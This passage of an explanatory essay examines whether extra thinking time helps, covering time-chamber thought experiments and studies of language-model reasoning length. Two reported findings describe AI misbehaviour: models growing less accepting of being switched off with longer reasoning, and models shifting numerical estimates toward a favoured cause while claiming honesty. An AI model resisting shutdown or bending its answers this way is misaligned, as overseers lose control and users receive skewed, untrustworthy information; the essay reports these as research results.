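That leaves contests where a head start is very valuable. A hedge fund might send in its analysts with a copy of all its data, and a software company might send in its programmers with a list of bugs. But other people would still have to review, test and ship the programmers' year's worth of changes at normal speed. Pure mathematicians could work well in the chamber, but Gwern doubts that mathematics is urgent enough to justify using it.

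One of his better uses for the chamber is studying ageing. Everything inside speeds up, so a monkey ages a year in a day, and a laboratory could finish a study in weeks. A person who only thinks faster has to watch her monkeys age at the usual rate, and at k = 1,000 she waits a thousand subjective years for each year of their lives.

Gwern then gives four reasons why an emulated brain would escape most of the chamber's limits:

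- It can use the internet and talk to people, and when the delays become painful it can switch to another task or slow itself down.
- It lives off the world's existing power plants and factories, so it doesn't need to bring its own supplies.
- It can get hold of new resources, and it has options that an ordinary person lacks.
- It doesn't age, so it can afford twelve doctorates.

He suspects that people who see little value in faster minds are picturing someone shut in the chamber.

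Gwern's first reason is persuasive even at his speedup of 365, where a web page that loads in one second seems to take about six minutes. At k = 1,000,000 the same page seems to take nearly 12 days. If a colleague answers an email after 12 hours, a person at k = 1,000 would experience a wait of 500 days, and a person at k = 1,000,000 a wait of almost 1,400 years. She can slow down to have the conversation, as Gwern says, but then she is thinking no faster than the colleague. The third reason partly depends on options that our thought experiment rules out, such as altering the mind. The fourth seems the most important, since it gives her the extra lifetimes.

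### Experiments that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking hard enough will solve any problem. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he attacks predictions that a superhuman machine would cure ageing within a few years of its creation. He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because the necessary data aren't there. Researchers have to run experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years because cells work at their own pace. Similarly, he says, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the problem, because somebody has to check them against the real thing.

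Kelly accepts that a superhuman mind would speed up science, but he objects to the word "instant". He later added in *The Thinkism Fallacy* that persistence sometimes beats intelligence, because the person who succeeds is the one who keeps repeating the experiment until it works. An accelerated person would need a great deal of persistence, though she might have it.

A long reply, *Think Twice* (2013), makes two points against him. First, people often have all the evidence they need and fail to use it. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but no balloon is known to have flown until 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone made a microscope. Second, scientists can run experiments faster, make them smaller, do many at once and choose better ones. The reply describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds in a single cycle.

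The balloons are good evidence that thought can be scarce even when data aren't, but they give little reason to think that more time would supply it. Millions of people lived in those civilisations over thousands of years, and many of them watched smoke rise, but none of them built a balloon. One could argue that a single long-lived inventor would do better, since she would build on her earlier attempts, while each of them started from scratch and had other things to do. She would still first have to wonder whether hot air could lift a person.

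*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers Kelly in more detail. It first concedes Amdahl's point. If a shopper spends two hours of a three-hour trip riding a horse to the shop and back, a car ten times as fast cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, not 18 minutes. It then lists ways thought can substitute for experiments. A thinker may realise that old observations already contain the answer, devise a quicker test, or run many crude tests together and separate the results afterwards. She may also skip the test and build something that works whichever of her ten best guesses is right.

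Some of these tactics do suit a person with far more time than data. Engineers use them on space probes, where a second attempt is so expensive that they spend years getting the first one right. The page also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because the researchers kept improving their methods. They did most of the mapping in the last two years. But that project had many laboratories and a lot of new equipment, and one fast thinker would have to persuade other people to build what she needed.

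General relativity shows that thought can produce new knowledge from existing data, without new experiments. Astronomers had known since the 1850s that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's final equations gave the right figure for the extra shift without any adjustment.

But the same history shows that early experiments can reveal errors a thinker hasn't noticed. In 1911 Einstein predicted how much the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and his figure was half the correct one. An expedition went to measure the bending during the 1914 eclipse, but the outbreak of war stopped the work. If it had succeeded, the astronomers would have found that Einstein was wrong. He corrected the figure in 1915 by further thought, without the measurement, but for four years he couldn't tell from his own reasoning that it was wrong.

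Quicker tests can mislead when they measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. Doctors could see that effect within days. In a large trial later, patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. A person with ten thousand years to study the earlier results might have suspected the drugs were dangerous, but confirming it required a slow trial that tracked deaths.

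Kelly is therefore right about medicine, where progress depends heavily on how long bodies take to respond, but much less right about subjects in which the evidence already exists. There are also questions that no amount of thought or skill would settle. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that any limit on a mind with unlimited computing power also applies to every lesser mind. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in London for a given afternoon next year, because tiny uncertainties in today's measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. The accelerated person would have the same problem even after a thousand years of calculation.

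### Minds that go stale

So far this section has assumed that the extra centuries of thought would be as good as the first. Vinge doubted this. He expected that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person, and he thought it would have to grow to live indefinitely. In his later replies, he could imagine living as himself for a thousand or even ten thousand years, but not for a million.

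At k = 1,000,000, a mind would reach that limit of three thousand subjective years in about 26 hours. Vinge also guessed that a fast mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 subjective years, so by his figures the mind would spend nearly all its life in the loop.

A person with many extra lifetimes to think would not run out of possible thoughts. Three hundred on/off switches can be set in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has vastly more parts than that. A more likely problem is that, with a fixed memory, she would eventually forget as fast as she learned. She could keep notes, but she would have to reread them. At 300 pages a year, she would have 300,000 pages after a thousand years, which would take about two years to read at 400 pages a day. After a million years, rereading everything would take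 about two thousand years.

Hanson expects decline for a different reason. In *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of emulated brains, he predicts that emulations would eventually wear out even though they have no bodies to fail. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* summarises his argument that complex adaptive systems such as brains become inflexible over time, so an emulation grows more fragile as it accumulates experience. Similarly, programmers who keep modifying a large program find each change harder than the last, until it is easier to write a new one. Lemire (2015) calls the general claim Hanson's law of computing and extends it to any software system, including advanced intelligences.

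If Hanson is right, more speed is useless beyond some point. Suppose a mind does good work for 200 subjective years and then goes stale. If the deadline is one year away, a speedup of k = 200 is enough to fit in all 200 years. With a speedup of a million, the mind would go stale in under two hours, having done no more good work.

There isn't much evidence on whether many lifetimes of thought would make a mind rigid. Old people find it harder to learn new things, but some of that comes from physical changes in the brain that an emulation might avoid. In the chess experiments on fixation, the grandmasters had practised the most and were the least distracted by the familiar win, which is evidence against a simple link between experience and rigidity. But they were only a few decades into their careers. Software may also be a bad guide to how a mind would age, because companies often leave a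 program in a mess when tidying it costs too much, while a thinker with centuries would have time to sort out her ideas.

Unlike a living person, an emulation could be saved at its best age and restarted from that copy whenever its thinking went stale. But each new copy would have to learn what its predecessor had discovered, so this approach would have most of the drawbacks of a succession of specialists. It would also lack the main benefit of succession, because every copy would start with the same training and blind spots.

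### Where a thousand years would count

Two ancient scripts from Crete illustrate which problems extra lifetimes could solve. Archaeologists found clay tablets in both at the start of the 20th century, when nobody could read either script. Linear B was deciphered in 1952, but Linear A still has not been.

Most of the evidence needed to decipher Linear B was already available. The classicist Alice Kober spent years on it in her spare time, used about 180,000 slips of paper to record patterns among the signs, and showed that word endings changed in a regular way. She died in 1950, aged 43. Each pattern she found made the next easier to find, and she could check her work against the tablets without leaving her desk. If she had thought a thousand times faster, she could have done another 40 years of study in a fortnight.

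Even with many extra lifetimes, Alice Kober might not have deciphered Linear B. She refused on principle to guess how the signs sounded. Michael Ventris, an architect who built on her results, did guess. He tried reading some of the words as Cretan place names, and the language turned out to be Greek, which surprised him because he had expected something like Etruscan for years. Besides time, Kober needed to be willing to try something she thought unsound. With a few spare centuries she might have tried it out of boredom, since a bad guess would have taken up little of her time.

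A tablet that Ventris hadn't seen when he worked out his readings also supported the decipherment. It had drawings of pots with different numbers of handles, and the words beside them, read with his system, described those pots in Greek.

The surviving Linear A inscriptions contain only about 7,400 signs, most of them in short lists. Scholars can guess many of the sounds from Linear B, but the words match no known language with any certainty. An accelerated person could compare them with every language on record and still end up with several readings that fit equally well. She would need more tablets to choose between those readings, and someone would have to excavate them.

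## What happens when a language model is given more time to think?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stays the same after its training ends and starts each attempt at a problem with no memory of the others. Researchers can therefore give it the same question hundreds of times, let it write anything from no reasoning to many pages before it answers, and compare the results. The extra tokens stand in for subjective time, so this is close to comparing c(D) with c(kD) in one unchanged mind. Psychologists can't run the same experiment on a person, because they can't wipe her memory of the problem between a one-minute attempt and a day-long one.

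But models differ from people. They have learned from far more text than anyone could read, yet they make some mistakes that no adult would make. How a model uses extra time also depends on its training. Developers turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model by training it to write long chains of reasoning and rewarding right answers, which changes how it reasons as well as how long it reasons. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra time. Experiments that vary the length of reasoning within one model are closer to the thought experiment of one person thinking faster.

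### Correcting its own mistakes

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from users' errors. He put the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or at the start of the model's answer, as if the model had written it. Because the wording was identical, a model that corrected the user's error had the knowledge to correct its own.

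The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own answer instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning, tested on problems from trivial sums to long calculations. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. People showed a similar weakness when they rejected their own arguments after researchers presented them as someone else's.

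Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often four of the models, and a reasoning version of each, reached the right answer after an error in their own output.

| Ordinary model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
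| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about the problem, and every run had the same limit of 1,024 tokens. On the trivial sums, at least, the models had plenty of tokens left to correct the error but ended their answers instead. A higher limit would not have helped them, just as thinking faster doesn't help someone who thinks she has finished.

These results are less impressive for errors that models make on their own. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to catch the rest. The main test also began with a wrong answer every time, so any tendency to doubt would have improved a model's score. It didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

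#### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People usually publish finished answers without their false starts, so training text rarely shows anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. In most of the ordinary training datasets he examined, the typical example contained no correcting words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

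To test this explanation, he trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model became better at correcting mathematical errors. It had apparently learned a general habit of checking, whereas a person who was only sped up would keep her old habits unless she changed them herself.

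He also found that two small models represented an error differently depending on whether it appeared in the user's turn or their own. Shifting a model's internal state towards the pattern for a user's error led it to correct more of its own errors. The word "Wait" hardly moved the state in that direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They treat an error as a disturbance that grows or shrinks by a factor g as the model writes. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when g is at least 1, and that a word like "Wait" overcomes it only if the word's effect exceeds (1 − g)/(1 + g).

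Their argument fails. Their proof derives the opposite condition, an effect weaker than the threshold, and then reverses it without a good reason. When g is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word should remove the blind spot. They also illustrate the success of "Wait" with g = 0.95, a value at which their own theory implies no blind spot. Tsui's explanation has much better support.

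### Longer reasoning and worse answers

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In some runs they asked for more or less reasoning. In others they did not specify how much, collected five answers to each question, and ranked the answers by the length of their reasoning.

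In one task, models had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, despite irrelevant probabilities in the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, or to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. In one version with five distractions and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest reasoning and 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy with the code distraction improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

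The models' written reasoning suggests that they often considered the simple answer, but went wrong when they returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them all. Some questions looked like famous puzzles. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead, rather like the chess players who kept returning to the smothered mate.

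In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and more on sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely corrected this, because it could check its theories against those examples.

The models were also tested on logic puzzles in which a set of clues determines who lives where or does which job. When the researchers didn't set the length of reasoning, longer attempts were less accurate. In the longest ones, the models tried every arrangement and questioned sound deductions. But an early mistake may lead a model both to write more and to fail more often, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the failures. When the researchers set the length, the results were mixed, and Claude Opus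 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again. The counting task is better evidence that extra reasoning reduces accuracy, because Claude Opus 4 did worse there with longer reasoning even when the researchers set the length.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but not how often it does. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high. The amounts of reasoning were also small compared with those in the thought experiment. The models were given at most about 16,000 tokens, or 13,000 words, which a person could say aloud in an hour and a half.

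#### Answers about preferences

Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off, a question without an agreed right answer. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71%. Longer reasoning moved the models' answers further apart, which fits Carlsmith's worry that reflection may not lead everyone to the same values. These answers may not reflect real preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4's responses often included doubts about whether they did.

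### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Some questions ask for a fact that nobody could work out by reasoning alone, such as the year a particular scientist won an award. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on such questions. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 mini, had no internet access and could answer "I don't know".

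Most models gained little or nothing from reasoning beyond a modest amount. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy was almost the same. The researchers lengthened the reasoning of five smaller open models by adding "Wait" each time a model was about to stop. Adding "Wait" had worked very well on Tsui's planted errors, but here accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend.

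Several models gave more wrong answers when they thought for longer, mainly because they became more willing to answer. On one set of questions, the share that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 tokens to 3,300. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. Grok-3 mini, however, made fewer errors with more reasoning, mostly because it declined more often.

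In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, treated the year as fairly certain, and gave it as its answer, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also found that when gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly, the wrong answer first appeared, on average, 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The reasoning was much longer at high effort, so the wrong answer may not have appeared any sooner in absolute terms, but most of the extra reasoning came after it.

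Zhao and colleagues also prove that thinking can't add information about an arbitrary fact. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model, and R the response it gives after any amount of reasoning. The model is the only link between the truth and the response, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If training taught the model nothing about somebody's birthday, the right side is zero, and the response can't be better than a guess however long the model reasons. The same is true of a person who has never heard the date, at any k.

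This argument doesn't apply when the thinker already has the information and needs time to use it, as in mathematics, or when she can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a search tool for a set of difficult research questions, and more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, almost 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and produced more wrong answers.

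### Systematic and random errors in long reasoning

Researchers can measure how much of a model's error is systematic by asking it the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. They split the error into squared bias (the systematic part) and variance (the random part), then calculated the share that was random. For the driver who forgets to allow for parking, whose squared error of 25 is made up of 9 from bias and 16 from variance, that share would be 64%.

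The random share was larger on questions that took the models longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers divided each question's answers into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning still had a larger random share, although the two groups were about equally accurate. So when models think for a long time and go wrong, they often go wrong differently each time. These results suggest that hard problems produce a good deal of this random error, whereas pessimists about speed tend to picture a thinker who repeats the same mistake.

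As in the logic puzzles, something may already have gone wrong in the answers that ran long. When the researchers instead gave the models larger reasoning budgets on difficult science questions, accuracy rose, and the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to go back and fix errors, but they did not test this.

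Random errors should cancel when a thinker combines many attempts. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same, as in the repeated-attempt calculation for the driver. A person would probably gain less because, unlike a model, she remembers her earlier attempts.

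### Reasoning until the answer is welcome

Models can also keep thinking for a bad reason. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The user mentioned a bet under which the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In half of the cases, the researchers reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without a bet, so an unbiased model would exceed it half the time.

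Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that helped the good cause about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time, the lowest rate among the leading models. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. The model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, insisting that it was being honest, and stopped at 36 million.

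For most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias, but Betley and colleagues warn that this may be an illusion, because models reasoned for longer when their first estimate was on the unwelcome side. Suppose a model makes 100 estimates. It stops at once on the 50 that start on the welcome side. It keeps revising the rest until 30 of them cross over, then stops with the other 20 still on the unwelcome side.

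| | Estimates | On the welcome side |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 50 | 100% |
| Long reasoning | 50 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 80% |

All of the bias comes from the extra reasoning, even though the long runs look less biased than the short ones. If the model had always kept its first estimate, only half of its estimates would have been on the welcome side. Its stopping rule is similar to that of the students who waited longer to accept an unwelcome medical result.

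This may not be the whole explanation, because Claude models were also less biased when the researchers chose a higher reasoning setting, which didn't depend on the model's first estimate. More thought may therefore have reduced the bias somewhat without removing it.

Newer models were not consistently less biased. Qwen3.6 was much less biased than Qwen3.5, and Kimi K2.6 was less biased than Kimi K2.5, but Claude Opus 4.8 was about as biased as Opus 4.6. A low score is hard to interpret, since a model may just have a weaker preference for the good cause. Gema, Zhao, Hägele and their colleagues mostly tested models from 2025, so the latest reasoning models may not have the same weaknesses.

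### Finding an answer and choosing it

A thinker with extra time can make many separate attempts at a problem instead of a single long one. Researchers distinguish coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, from selection, choosing the right attempt.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and its other answers vary widely. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding the right answer at least once. But if it then chooses its most common answer, it will almost certainly be wrong, whereas a single attempt would have a 5% chance of being right.

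Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use the term "modal ceiling" for the limit on sampling many answers from a model and choosing the most common. With enough attempts, this method gets a problem right only if the model's most likely answer is correct. Its score therefore levels off at the share of problems where that is the case, even if coverage, the share with at least one correct attempt, keeps rising. They argue that the choice usually settles within a few dozen attempts, but it takes more when the leading answers are almost equally likely. A model that is right 60% of the time on a two-option problem still gains a lot of accuracy between 11 attempts and 101.

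They also describe a correlation ceiling, which limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a model's success rate. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, then n attempts are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth about ten, and no number of attempts is worth more than that. This is the same limit that stopped the driver from improving his estimate by repeating it.

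Coverage has a limit too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the others, its average is 5%. But 100 attempts at each problem will solve only half of the set, not the 99% expected if the model had a 5% chance on every problem.

#### How well an imperfect judge can choose

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that a model can often do much better than it does by choosing its most common answer. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with hidden tests that show whether a solution works. The model solved 67.0% of the problems with one attempt. When it made eight attempts at each problem, at least one was right on 79.0% of them.

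The selector had no access to the hidden tests. It discarded attempts that a critic rejected, compared the others in pairs several times, and chose the one that won the most comparisons. This raised the score to 76.4%, achieving more than three-quarters of the possible gain. On two sets of mathematics problems, the same approach achieved 85% and 77% of the possible gain, far more than a majority vote did.

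The comparisons needn't be very reliable, as long as the judge usually prefers the better solution. Repeating independent comparisons then makes the final choice more accurate, as repeated attempts do on a two-option problem. If the judge usually prefers the worse solution, repetition makes the wrong choice more likely. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that selection can lower the score when the judge is biased in this way.

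Better information also helped the judge. For one fixed set of solutions by Qwen3.6-27B, a judge captured 24% of the possible gain, and 40% when it could see more of the software that the solutions were meant to fix. An accelerated person who has written eight solutions might choose better among them if she first studied the problem's background.

An external check, such as a proof checker or a good set of tests, removes most of the difficulty of choosing among attempts. A thinker who has one can discard her failures and keep the attempt that works, so she solves nearly every problem that at least one of her attempts gets right. Without one, she may find the right answer and still submit a wrong one.

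### Problems that nobody has solved

More time looks most promising in research mathematics, where a wrong idea does little harm if somebody can check the final proof. Suppose a model works on 68 open problems, solving two on a fixed budget and another three after many more attempts. Since nobody had solved these problems before, the model couldn't have recalled the answers.

The increase from two to five would be a gain in coverage, but it wouldn't show what one longer attempt would have achieved. Still, a mathematician who solved three more open problems by trying again would consider the extra time worthwhile.

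The other 63 problems would remain unsolved. If the model had failed a few dozen times on one of them, nobody could tell whether its chance of solving the problem on each attempt was 1% or zero.
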